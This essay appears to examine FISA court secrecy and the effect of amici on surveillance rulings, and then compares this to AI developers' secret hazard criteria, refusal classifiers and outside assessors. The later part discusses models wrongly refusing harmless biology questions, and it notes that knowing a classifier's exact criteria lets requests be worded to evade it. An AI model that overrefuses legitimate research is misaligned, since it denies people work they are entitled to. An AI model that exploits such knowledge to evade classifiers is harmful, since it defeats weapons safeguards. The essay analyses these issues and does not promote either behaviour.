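The government's public documentation describes the limit differently, saying that officials review such rulings "within 180 days of issuance" (quoted in VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling*, 2026). By that count, the time for the March 17 opinion ran out on September 13, the date the government had led people to expect. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, treats that date as the statutory deadline, and Wyden's office had earlier described the law in similar terms. Under the statute's wording, however,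 September 13 was the legal deadline only if the review began on the day the court issued the opinion.

The difference did not help the government for long. If Cotton and Warner were right that the review was under way by April 30, its 180 days ended no later than October 27. Officials could argue that the senators had only assumed a review had started. They could also point out that the limit applies to finishing the review, and that Congress set no separate deadline for publishing the result. These arguments fit the text, but they would let officials postpone publication indefinitely by never starting a review. A deadline that ran from the date of the opinion would avoid this problem.

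On October 26 WIRED reported that Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff had written to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Todd Blanche, the Attorney General. They accused the administration of breaking the law and asked it to explain the delay and name the officials responsible by November 6. That date passed too, and the opinion was still secret on November 28, according to Rijo. The senators believed the administration was holding the opinion back until Congress renewed the programme. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits a slow argument between agencies over what to black out.

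Congress could have done more than write letters. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* explains that House rules allow the House Intelligence Committee to vote to disclose classified information in the public interest. The President has five days to object in writing, and if he does, the committee can ask the full House to decide. Congress can also pass a statute ordering declassification. These steps are drastic, and legislators who support a programme have little reason to take them. But since Congress could take them, the executive branch's control over publication is partly Congress's choice.

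### The government's case and the prospects for renewal

In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the Director of the CIA wrote to Congress asking it to restore and extend Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Officials have long opposed the main condition critics want to attach, a warrant requirement for searches that look for Americans. They argue it would make agencies ignore threats in information they had lawfully collected. Christopher Wray, a former FBI director, added that agents usually run these searches early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence to get a warrant.

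That is a serious argument about warrants, but it does not justify keeping the March opinion secret. If the filtering tools let staff avoid the approvals and records that Congress had already required, legislators would want to know before deciding whether those safeguards were an adequate substitute for a warrant. They and the people who elect them could find out from a redacted opinion that identifies no targets.

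Supporters of renewal wanted to act before the new Congress met. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes Warner and Representative Jim Himes, a senior Democrat on intelligence matters, as pressing for a vote in the weeks after the November elections. Baratta thought the incoming Democratic majority would probably demand more changes. As of November 18, it was unsettled whether an extension would go into the annual defence bill, and by early December Congress had not restored the law.

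### Suing to read the law

In October, the privacy group EPIC requested the March opinion under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. When the Director's office failed to respond, EPIC sued on November 24 in the federal trial court in Washington. It chose an ordinary court and statute, perhaps because earlier attempts to claim a constitutional right to FISA court opinions had failed.

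Those attempts relied on the First Amendment. In a series of cases about criminal trials, the Supreme Court had held that the public has a right to attend certain proceedings. Judges ask whether such proceedings have traditionally been open and whether openness helps them work properly. In 2007, the ACLU asked the FISA court for several opinions on this basis. Judge Bates refused because the court had no tradition of openness and he thought the damage from public access would greatly outweigh the benefits.

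The first part of the test, a tradition of openness, is nearly impossible for the FISA court to meet because Congress created it to work in secret. Changes in the court's work do not give it such a tradition, and the precedents Bates had to apply did not distinguish between a judge's order on one suspect and an opinion on what a public statute means.

After the Snowden leaks, the ACLU and a Yale Law School clinic tried again, asking for the court's opinions on bulk collection. In January 2017 Judge Collyer dismissed the request for lack of standing. All eleven FISA judges then reheard the question and disagreed with Collyer, six to five. Collyer, then the presiding judge, certified the question to the Court of Review.

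The Court of Review appointed Laura Donohue, the Georgetown professor on the panel, as amicus. The assignment was unusual because the people seeking access already had their own lawyers in the case, and everyone could discuss the question in public. In March 2018 the court held that the ACLU and the clinic could bring their claim, whether or not it eventually succeeded. Donohue's appointment shows that the panel can help with disputes about publication as well as surveillance, but it did not lead to the release of any opinions.

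In February 2020 Collyer rejected the claim on its merits, finding no First Amendment right of access. The ACLU appealed, but in April the Court of Review ruled that it had no jurisdiction because the ACLU was neither the government nor a company that had received an order. The Court of Review had heard from the ACLU two years earlier only because the FISA court had referred the question to it.

The FISA court then decided that it, too, lacked jurisdiction over such requests, and turned away another ACLU motion for its opinions. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in November 2021. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented and asked, "If these matters are not worthy of our time, what is?" The government had argued that even the Supreme Court could not review the FISA courts' refusals. If that is right, a member of the public cannot challenge them in any court.

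EPIC's suit avoids this problem because Congress gave people a right to sue when an agency withholds records. It is still hard to win because the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified information, and judges usually defer to officials about what disclosure would damage. But agencies must release whatever parts of a record they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so EPIC can ask for the legal reasoning without the operational details. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, brought a similar suit for Judge Bates's 2011 opinion on upstream collection, and the government released a redacted version in August 2013. By then Snowden's leaks had made much of the programme public, so there was less left to protect.

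## Judging whether amici changed decisions

Since 2015 the government has released enough of the FISA courts' opinions for outsiders to examine whether amici change judges' decisions. The answer depends partly on what counts as a change.

An amicus clearly succeeds if a judge refuses surveillance that the judge would otherwise have approved. The judge might also approve it on narrower terms, such as requiring the FBI to destroy data about people who are not targets. Even when the government gets everything it wants, the judge may have to give better reasons, which later judges can test. An amicus who loses can also leave others something to use, such as a published brief or a new reporting requirement.

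Showing that an amicus changed a decision requires knowing what the judge would have decided alone. Judges do not appoint amici at random, and a judge who already doubts the government's case is more likely to want help, so the government might do worse in cases with amici even if the amici contributed nothing. Some of the largest effects of amici may also leave no ruling to study. Patel and Koreh report that between 2017 and 2019 the government withdrew or changed six applications after learning that a court was considering appointing an amicus.

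It is hard to credit an amicus with a narrower order because the government often amends a proposal before the judge rules, and officials may black out the limits in the public version. A reader needs the amicus's brief to tell whether an opinion answers its best points. Patel and Koreh found public briefs for only six of the 13 cases they counted, and for the rest they relied on what the judge chose to repeat. A record that others can use may take years to have an effect, and by then much else will have changed.

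The courts could produce better evidence with little effort. A judge could write down a provisional decision before reading the amicus's brief, and the annual report could include the number of cases in which the final decision differed. Publishing that number would reveal nothing about any particular case, though judges might dislike a public count of how often they changed their minds.

### The first four cases

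In June 2015, the government asked the FISA court to let it continue the bulk collection of phone records for the 180 days before a new statute's ban took effect. Kenneth Cuccinelli asked to take part, arguing that Section 215 did not authorize the collection and that storing and searching the records violated the Fourth Amendment. The Second Circuit had accepted the Section 215 argument in open court in May, in *Clapper*. Judge Mosman rejected it and let the collection continue. He wrote that the Second Circuit's decision did not bind the FISA court, and that Congress had since chosen a transition period in full knowledge of the programme. The two rulings are therefore not a direct comparison, because Mosman was interpreting a statute that Congress had not yet passed when the Second Circuit ruled.

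The government then asked to keep the old records for three months after the collection ended. NSA technicians wanted to use them to check the new, targeted records, and the government also had to preserve evidence for lawsuits about the programme. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Briefing Order* (2015) directed Preston Burton, a defence lawyer, to address whether the USA FREEDOM Act prohibited keeping the old records.

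Burton accepted that the act did not require the NSA to destroy the records immediately, but he urged the court to ask who had access to them, how securely the NSA stored them and what exactly the technicians would do. He also questioned whether the government should keep billions of irrelevant records because of its own "stubborn procedural challenges" in the lawsuits. According to Patel and Koreh, Mosman approved both requests on November 24 without engaging with these points. The emptywheel blog post *How FISC Amicus Preston Burton Helped Michael Mosman Shore Up FISC's Authority* (2015) found the result unsurprising but said the process deserved attention because Burton was the first truly neutral amicus to take part. The case is a poor test of whether amici change decisions, since Burton had conceded the main legal question.

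Amy Jeffress disagreed with the government more directly. The court appointed her in August 2015 for the yearly Section 702 review and chose two issues, which she set out in her *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2015). The issues were how agencies searched the collected data for information about Americans, and whether agencies could keep data for lawsuits when their rules would otherwise require them to destroy it.

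Jeffress did not object to searches by the NSA and the CIA, whose analysts had to write down why a search for an American was likely to find foreign intelligence. FBI agents had no such rule and could search the data while investigating ordinary crimes. In a passage that emptywheel quotes, she argued that the FISA process "cannot be used as a device to investigate wholly unrelated ordinary crimes". She thought each search needed its own justification under the Fourth Amendment, even if the government had collected the data lawfully. She wanted the FBI to write down its reasons, as the other agencies did, but did not call for the warrants that privacy groups wanted.

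In November Judge Hogan approved the search rules the government had asked for, which the court had accepted since 2009. FISA lets agencies keep and share evidence of crimes, so he thought that forbidding them to look for it would be a strained reading of the statute. He also found that searches about ordinary crimes "rarely, if ever" turned up Section 702 data. To check this, he ordered the FBI to report each time its staff reviewed information about an American after a search that was not meant to find foreign intelligence.

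Readers could easily have underestimated what Jeffress had done. A collection of FISA documents at Georgetown Law lists the ruling as a rejection of her constitutional concerns, which is correct but omits the reporting duty. Officials also did not release her brief at first, and, as emptywheel pointed out, Hogan had cited little of the ten or more pages in which she criticized the FBI's searches.

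The fourth case was the Court of Review's 2016 ruling on the digits that people press after a call connects. The government collected them with a pen register, which FISA defines as a device that does not record the contents of communications. Marc Zwillinger argued that all the digits were contents, so the government needed a warrant based on probable cause. Ordinary federal courts supported his position, having uniformly refused to treat these digits as mere dialling data in criminal investigations. The FISA court, however, had allowed the collection since at least 2006 because the government had no technical means of separating phone numbers from other digits, such as bank passwords, though the court generally barred investigators from using the passwords.

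The Court of Review held that further phone numbers were not contents. It also held that the government could collect other digits along with them if it used reasonably available technology to try to avoid doing so. The court considered the intrusion on privacy small and the need for intelligence great. The FBI went on collecting the digits as before. But the judges had to explain in a published opinion why they differed from the criminal courts, and they might have explained this less fully without Zwillinger's brief to answer.

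### The FBI's searches for Americans

By 2018 the court knew much more about the FBI's searches. The FBI had run over three million on a single system in 2017, counting searches for both Americans and foreigners. Each search of Section 702 data had to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, and at least 78,475 searches in 2017 and 2018 did not meet that standard. In one episode, the FBI ignored its general counsel's advice and searched for 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to FBI buildings and computer systems.

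Jeffress returned for the 2018 review with Jonathan Cedarbaum and John Cella, a lawyer at her firm. According to Patel and Koreh, they and the government disagreed on four main points before Judge Boasberg:

- Congress had just required the FBI to keep a record of every search term that related to an American. The FBI recorded all its search terms together, without marking which were for Americans. The government argued that Congress had recognized the limits of the FBI's systems and had not meant to make it separate them. Boasberg thought the amici had "the better of the exchange" and told the FBI to comply.
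- The amici again wanted the FBI to write down its reasons. Boasberg found that the FBI's rules, as its staff had applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He required staff to record why a search for an American met the standard before they read any contents it returned. The amici had originally wanted the reasons written before the search itself, but told him that the narrower rule would be adequate.
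- The amici argued that each search needed its own Fourth Amendment analysis. Boasberg preferred the court's usual approach of weighing the reasonableness of the whole programme, which effectively closed off the argument for a warrant.
- Congress had required advance notice before the NSA resumed collecting messages that merely mentioned a target. The amici argued that this covered data from internet companies' own storage as well as data from the main networks. Boasberg agreed, but accepted the government's position that the NSA's new form of collection was limited to messages to or from targets. He ordered the government to report on how it checked this.

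Boasberg did little about "batch queries", in which the FBI searches for a group of people at once. An agent might learn, for example, that one employee of a company is planning a crime but not know which one. The FBI held that the agent could search for every employee if the batch as a whole was likely to find something, even though most of the individual searches were not. This resembles the government's argument in 2006 that all phone records were relevant because some of them were. Patel and Koreh could not tell what the amici thought of the FBI's position, because their 2018 briefs were not public. The amici's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2019) to the Court of Review shows their position on appeal. One section argues that the FBI's proposed rule on batches was not enough to prevent improper searches.

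The government appealed, and in July 2019 the Court of Review upheld Boasberg's ruling on the records of search terms. Because the FBI would have to rewrite its rules anyway, the judges did not decide whether the old ones had violated the Constitution. They encouraged the FBI to require written reasons, but suggested that an agent might need only to write a single sentence or tick a ready-made option. The FBI adopted the requirement, and the FISA court approved the new rules in September.

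The rule may do little to make agents think if they can choose a reason from a menu. But it would give the Justice Department's auditors some of the basic information they had lacked about why agents ran their searches. The amici could not appeal the points they had lost. Later that year, the Second Circuit decided the appeal of a man convicted partly on evidence from Section 702. It held that searching stored data needs its own Fourth Amendment analysis, a position Jeffress had twice failed to persuade the FISA court to accept.

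### Rulings from 2020 to 2025

When Patel and Koreh did their research, no published case showed an amicus taking part in an application to watch a particular target. Officials released one in September 2020, according to a summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In that case, Judge Collyer ruled in March 2020 on an FBI application involving three phone numbers. FISA requires probable cause to believe that the target uses each "facility" under surveillance. David Kris and Ben Johnson, a former NSA computer scientist, argued for a narrow definition of "facility", which officials redacted from the public version. Collyer granted the order using the word's broad, ordinary meaning. She chose that meaning partly because the statute pairs "facilities" with "places", and partly because she thought a narrow reading would stop the government from getting help from some companies.

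Two later rulings were less one-sided. *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), describes them without revealing the techniques. In the first, from September 2021, the FBI wanted to use a new method of physical search against foreigners. The court put four questions to the amici and the government, including whether the method counted as a physical search and whether the proposed orders were specific enough. It found probable cause that the targets used or owned the property only after imposing further limits on what the FBI could acquire. It also ordered the FBI to destroy data that did not belong to the targets.

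The second ruling, in April 2022, concerned a highly sensitive NSA technique for use against overseas targets. The court extended its review partly to get more written argument from the amicus and the government. In March the government changed its targeting and minimization procedures to address problems that the court and the amicus had raised, and the court then approved the technique. ODNI does not separate the amicus's objections from the judge's, so the amicus may have found the problems or merely agreed with a judge who had already seen them. The agencies also published this account in May 2023, when they had a reason to emphasize the amici's part because they wanted Congress to renew Section 702.

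The first ruling under the 2024 Act came that September. ODNI (2025) explains that the court asked amici whether the act's general ban on FBI searches solely for evidence of crime covered data collected under older certifications. The court held that it did not, but this made no immediate difference because the FBI's rules already applied the ban to all the data. The court also asked amici about the NSA's rules for checking foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States, and found the rules lawful.

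In January 2025 the court appointed an amicus and then refused the government's request to use a surveillance technique under Title I of FISA, which covers individual targets. According to ODNI, the court found that the proposed use did not meet the statute's requirements. These include the "facilities" requirement, which Kris and Johnson had wanted to read narrowly in 2020.

This is the government's clearest defeat in a case with an amicus, but that does not prove the amicus caused it. The court denied 29 applications in whole or in part in 2023–2024, far more than the number of cases in which it appointed an amicus. The judge may also have appointed the amicus because the technique already looked doubtful. Still, before the judge ruled against the government on the law, someone outside the judge's staff had a chance to test the government's reading of the statute.

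The amici's role is easier to see in the review of the new certification on international drug trafficking. In 2025 they warned that the certification would give the NSA staff who vet travellers access to much more information about Americans. The court addressed this in a February 2025 opinion, and the government tightened its limits on sharing the information, according to a 2026 staff report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

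*A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, raised the concern that these limits were "overkill". If intelligence files link a traveller to an American drug smuggler, border officials might need the American's name, but the NSA could decide that the name had no significant intelligence value. The post shows that a supporter of the programme thought the change had a real drawback, but it relied on the board's account, so it does not independently confirm the amici's influence.

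| Ruling | Question | Outcome | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Continuing bulk phone records for 180 days | Approved | Nothing |
| November 2015 | Keeping old phone records | Approved | Nothing visible |
| November 2015 | FBI searches for Americans | Approved | New duty to report some searches |
| April 2016 | Digits dialled after a call connects | Approved | A published explanation, but no change in collection |
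| 2018, appeal 2019 | FBI searches for Americans | Government lost in part | Written reasons and separate records of searches for Americans |
| March 2020 | Meaning of "facility" | Approved | Nothing visible |
| September 2021 | New physical search method | Approved with limits | Less data acquired, and destruction of non-target data |
| April 2022 | Sensitive NSA technique | Approved after amendments | NSA targeting and minimization procedures |
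| September 2024 | Crime-only searches and travel checks | Approved | Nothing visible |
| January 2025 | Surveillance technique under Title I | Refused | The government could not use it as proposed |
| 2025 | Drug certification and travel checks | Approved | Tighter limits on sharing Americans' information |

### A "mixed at best" record

Patel and Koreh made the most systematic attempt to judge the amici's record. They counted 17 appointments in 13 cases over about five years, then read the 45 decisions the FISA courts had released since the 2015 act. Decisions were available for nine of the 13 cases. They asked whether judges had appointed amici in all the critical cases, and whether amici had made the courts less likely to endorse the government's position. They concluded that the record was "mixed at best".

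Their total of 13 should probably be 12. They counted the 2019 appointments of Kris and Johnson as two cases but warned that there might have been only one, and the ruling on "facilities" names both men as amici in the same matter.

On their account, judges mostly rejected arguments based on the decisions of ordinary courts, because they considered foreign intelligence a special case. They also rarely reversed their own earlier approvals. They forced changes only when the evidence of rule-breaking was overwhelming, and those changes were mostly modest procedures. But the amici made the courts address arguments about civil liberties, and the published opinions gave Congress and the press something to criticize.

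Patel and Koreh acknowledge that they adopted the perspective of people who wanted to reform the court. On that view, an amicus who agrees with the government has had no effect. But if Burton was right that the act allowed the NSA to keep the old records, a ruling against the government would have been a mistake, and the best an amicus could do was ask how the NSA would look after the records. A fair test would also count bad arguments that an amicus helped the judge reject, but nobody can do that without deciding independently what the law requires.

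The later rulings make the amici's record look better than it did in 2021. The government won all four cases from 2015 and 2016. In the six rulings from 2020 to 2025, it won twice without a visible concession, accepted new limits three times and lost once. The improvement could be partly an illusion, because there are so few cases and officials decide which opinions meet the standard for release. But Patel and Koreh thought the record might improve as judges got used to amici and new judges joined the court.

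### More favourable views

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff thought the court and the government considered amici's positions carefully, "frequently crediting their arguments". They based this on access that outside scholars lack, including discussions with the agencies, but they described only one example in detail, the one about travel vetting. The board also had just one member at the time, and Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that its staff issued the report under a special policy for operating without a three-member quorum.

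Peter Swire, a law professor who had served on the review group that Obama appointed in 2013, testified in 2016 as an expert for Facebook in an Irish case about sending Europeans' data to the United States. After studying the FISA court's declassified opinions, he concluded that it provided independent and effective oversight, partly because of how it had dealt with agencies that broke its rules. His conclusion fits the court's history, but much of that history predates the 2015 act. If Swire was right, the judges were better at checking the government than their critics believed, which makes it harder to argue that they needed amici to do it.

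Judges have differed on how useful amici are. Judge Boasberg credited the amici by name with the better argument on one issue and adopted their proposed remedy on another. Judge Saylor doubted that he needed help with a question he found easy, and suggested that expense or delay might sometimes be a reason not to appoint an amicus. Former FISA judges told the privacy board that opposing views would help judges, but they said this before the amicus panel existed.

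Amici have also disagreed about their role. Patel and Koreh report that Jeffress saw hers as advising Judge Hogan on whether the government's procedures met the legal requirements on the two issues he had chosen. At a 2015 hearing, she told him that she was not there to argue for privacy in general. Cuccinelli and Zwillinger made much broader arguments.

Jeffress's approach got more results. She asked for written reasons, which two other agencies already gave, and got them after three years, whereas Zwillinger asked for a warrant and got nothing. But this comparison favours amici who ask for little. If Jeffress had demanded a warrant in 2015, she would probably have lost, but the Second Circuit might later have had a fuller argument to draw on. A judge facing that demand might also have accepted written reasons sooner, as a compromise.

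### Why the government lost when it did

The main alternative explanation for the amici's best result is that the FBI had been caught breaking the rules. Jeffress proposed nearly the same remedy for nearly the same problem in 2015 and 2018, but won only the second time. By then the evidence had changed to include tens of thousands of improper searches. There was an amicus both times, so the presence of one cannot explain the difference.

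The comparison is imperfect because a different judge decided the second case, there were more amici, and Congress had added new requirements for searches in the meantime. One of those requirements, to record search terms for Americans, was so clear that Patel and Koreh thought it would have been difficult to rule any other way. Judges had also acted on serious breaches without an amicus, as Judge Bates did in 2011 and Judge Collyer in 2016.

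The breaches probably explain why Boasberg found a violation, while the amici's arguments more likely explain his choice of remedy. He could have demanded more training or audits, but he chose a remedy that Jeffress had worked out in detail three years earlier, when the court was not ready to adopt it. That is a real contribution, though a smaller one than persuading a judge that a programme is illegal.

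Jeffress's defeat in 2015 may also have helped expose the problem. Patel and Koreh call the reporting duty that Hogan imposed "critical" to the later case. The public figures only weakly support this. They show eight reviews of the relevant kind from 2016 to 2019, six of them in December 2018, after Boasberg had ruled. The agencies seem to have used a narrower definition for the public count than Hogan's order required, so the court may have received more reports. But the evidence of large numbers of improper searches probably came mostly from the Justice Department's audits.

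According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the department's auditors also found the FBI's first filtering tool while reviewing a field office. The court appointed amici for the Section 702 review that followed, but they could not have learned of the tool from the FBI's written procedures. The 60-day limit that the court's March 2025 opinion applied to that review also left them little time to look for unreported problems.

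A party with something at stake may matter more than an amicus. In 2022 an unnamed company that refused to comply with a Section 702 directive won without an amicus. According to a summary at Georgetown Law, the judge accepted that the case raised a novel or significant question but found it inappropriate to appoint amici, partly because the company's lawyers were already opposing the government. The company had its own reasons to fight and the right to answer the government's appeal, and the case involved no pattern of violations that would have made the judges suspicious.

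The FISA court's earlier approvals may explain some of the amici's defeats. The court had been approving the FBI's searches for about six years when Jeffress first objected to them, and had allowed the collection of dialled digits for about ten when Zwillinger appeared. The three cases in which the government accepted limits after 2020, and the one it lost, all involved a new technique or a new certification. A judge who has not yet approved a practice can restrict it without admitting a mistake. Collyer's 2020 ruling on "facilities" does not fit this pattern, since she adopted a new interpretation and still sided with the government.

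The January 2025 refusal is the best evidence that amici can succeed even when the government has not already broken the rules. The court refused on the legal ground that the proposed use of the technique did not satisfy FISA, and the government had not yet used it in that way. If amici can sometimes help stop unlawful surveillance before it starts, they do something audits cannot. One refusal is not enough to show how often that happens.

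## What AI developers keep secret about hazardous knowledge and who checks it now

A FISA judge interprets a statute that anyone can read, even when the interpretation is secret. With AI models, a private company writes the hazard criteria behind its model's refusals, which define what knowledge is too dangerous for the model to learn or give out. The company also applies these criteria and decides who may read them.

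Secret hazard criteria are less serious than secret law. A scientist whose question is refused can ask another company's model or go to a library, and nobody has searched her records. But the leading developers worry about the same weapons and sometimes share safeguards, so the other model may refuse her too.

### Where the criteria act

When a vaccine researcher asks a model why some strains of a virus escape antibodies that stop others, the developer may already have shaped the answer by choosing what the model learned. In an experiment Anthropic described in August 2025, the company used a program to score documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and left the high-scoring ones out of the training data. This removed about a third of the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of hazardous knowledge, with little effect on its other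 abilities.

If a developer removes too much, the researcher gets a vague or mistaken answer instead of a refusal, so she cannot tell that a rule affected it. Outsiders also have little information. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, gave OpenAI a score of zero for explaining how it acquires training data.

The developer can also train the model to refuse. People or other models label sample answers as acceptable or unacceptable under the criteria, and the developer adjusts the model until it gives acceptable ones. The model then responds to the researcher's question using patterns learned from these examples rather than by looking up a rule. It may therefore refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, and even someone who has read the criteria may not be able to explain a particular refusal.

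Classifiers are separate programs that read the request, the answer or both, and give a score. Above a chosen cutoff, the system blocks the answer or flags the conversation for review. Lowering that cutoff catches more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. In early 2025 Anthropic described classifiers trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The list allowed recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. OpenAI described a two-stage system when it released GPT-5 that August. A fast program picked out conversations about biology, and a slower model then decided which category of biological threat information, if any, an answer belonged to.

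Mistakes are easiest to investigate in a classifier, because the developer can record the score and test a correction without retraining the main model. But the criteria can also change quickly. Anthropic says it regularly updates its usage policy and classifiers based on how people use its models, so the researcher might get an answer one month and a refusal the next.

### Why biology is difficult

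Knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher anticipate a new strain could also help someone make one. A hospital engineer and an attacker might both want to know how long a germ survives in the air.

Developers can restrict the level of detail in a model's answers instead of banning whole topics. A topic ban would be simple to apply, but banning discussion of how viruses escape antibodies would hinder a great deal of vaccine research. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its models should explain sensitive biology in general terms but avoid giving steps that somebody could act on. This works well for a student but less well for a scientist who already knows the general explanation and wants to find out why her experiment failed.

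The user's purpose would be a better guide, but the model has only what she types. Scientific training does not prove good intentions. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a biosecurity expert who reviewed the report before its release, describing state-sponsored weapons developers using leading models.

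A user may also ask twenty individually harmless questions whose answers together come close to a usable method. A classifier that reads one message at a time would miss this, but one that reads the whole conversation may flag a long, honest research project.

The possible harms are also unequal. A wrongful refusal may waste a researcher's afternoon or occasionally delay something important, whereas one answer that should have been refused could, in the worst case, contribute to an epidemic. That is a good reason to accept some wrongful refusals, but it doesn't show how many, and a developer who never hears about the harm they do will probably accept too many. Losing customers to less cautious models gives developers a reason to refuse less, but a company may not notice if only a few virologists leave.

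### What developers publish and withhold

The leading developers publish much more detail about when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards than about which answers those safeguards should block. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls a model's biological capability "high" if the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar level for models that could significantly help people cause mass casualties. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, includes a revised threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons and a section on what the company redacts.

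The vaccine researcher can learn from these documents that her model probably has biological safeguards, but not whether they would block her question. To judge that, she has the companies' usage policies and a few broad categories and examples. Developers generally keep secret the detailed definitions, the examples they use to train and test classifiers, and the scores at which a classifier blocks an answer.

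Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of the information "could be useful to malicious actors", and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. The first reason is strong for the most detailed criteria. A precise list of forbidden techniques would show an attacker which ones were worth learning, and anyone who knew exactly what a classifier blocks could word a request to narrowly avoid being blocked.

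The risk of helping attackers is a weaker reason for withholding general rules. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a rule that a model may explain why strains escape antibodies but may not help design such a strain, while the researcher would learn whether to rephrase her question or give up. The commercial reason seems weaker still, since a definition of dangerous biology reveals little about how to build a better model, although the methods used to train a good classifier might reveal more.

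### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic built one classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024 to see whether it gave away dangerous information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

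According to Anthropic, NNSA gave it a list of "nuclear risk indicators" after about a year of tests, to separate conversations about building weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company, and kept other information secret. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. They used sample prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test cases, ran them through the classifier and sent back the results. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process. This let both sides test the classifier without NNSA revealing its secrets or Anthropic revealing its users' conversations.

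In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were about weapons. If there were 300 prompts, for example, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 per cent of harmless prompts could still flag none of those 80. Even a rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 wrong flags for every million harmless nuclear conversations.

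Real conversations proved harder to classify. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, it flagged people who were only discussing events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarized several flagged conversations together, correctly labeled these conversations harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who had entered deliberately alarming prompts without knowing it was running. These results suggest it was useful as a monitor, where a mistake leads to a second look. A system that blocked answers immediately would need a lower error rate, because a mistake would deny the user an answer before anyone could review it.

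NNSA checked harmless prompts as well as dangerous ones, so the process tested for both kinds of error. But NNSA had also written the indicators, so it was checking whether the classifier followed NNSA's own list. Anthropic's account mentions no nuclear engineer or university lecturer whose job was to argue that an indicator was too broad. The company planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. That would spread a good safeguard, but it would also spread any overly broad indicator, and users could no longer avoid the mistake by switching models.

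Nuclear weapons are also the easiest case, because American law treats most information about their design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, and the government has decades of practice deciding what that covers. Biology has no comparable body of secrets, and biologists publish most of their work.

### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment, a workspace, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to redact information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides whether a piece of information belongs in one.

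The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes the limits on METR's access in more detail. METR's team does not normally see customer data, legally privileged material or the internal design of the models. Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators also work with other companies and might leak it by accident. METR may say publicly what access it had and whether it thought a redaction was justified. FISA amici have no such way to complain, though METR still cannot publish the disputed material.

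Excluding customer data makes sense for privacy, but the vaccine researcher's refused request is customer data. Without an exception or the researcher's permission, the reviewers could read the hazard criteria but not the conversations in which those criteria gave the wrong result.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows how much a redaction power can remove. Its terms let the company redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories in the October announcement. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a sound reason for this subject, but readers had to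 take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

An outside reader can still correct a misleading public account. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was defensible, but only someone who had read the private version could see how close the estimate was to two. A company could similarly describe wrongful refusals as "rare" when its private figures showed they were common among biologists.

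### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, starting in early December. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and many records of earlier tests. OpenAI approves each staff member, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

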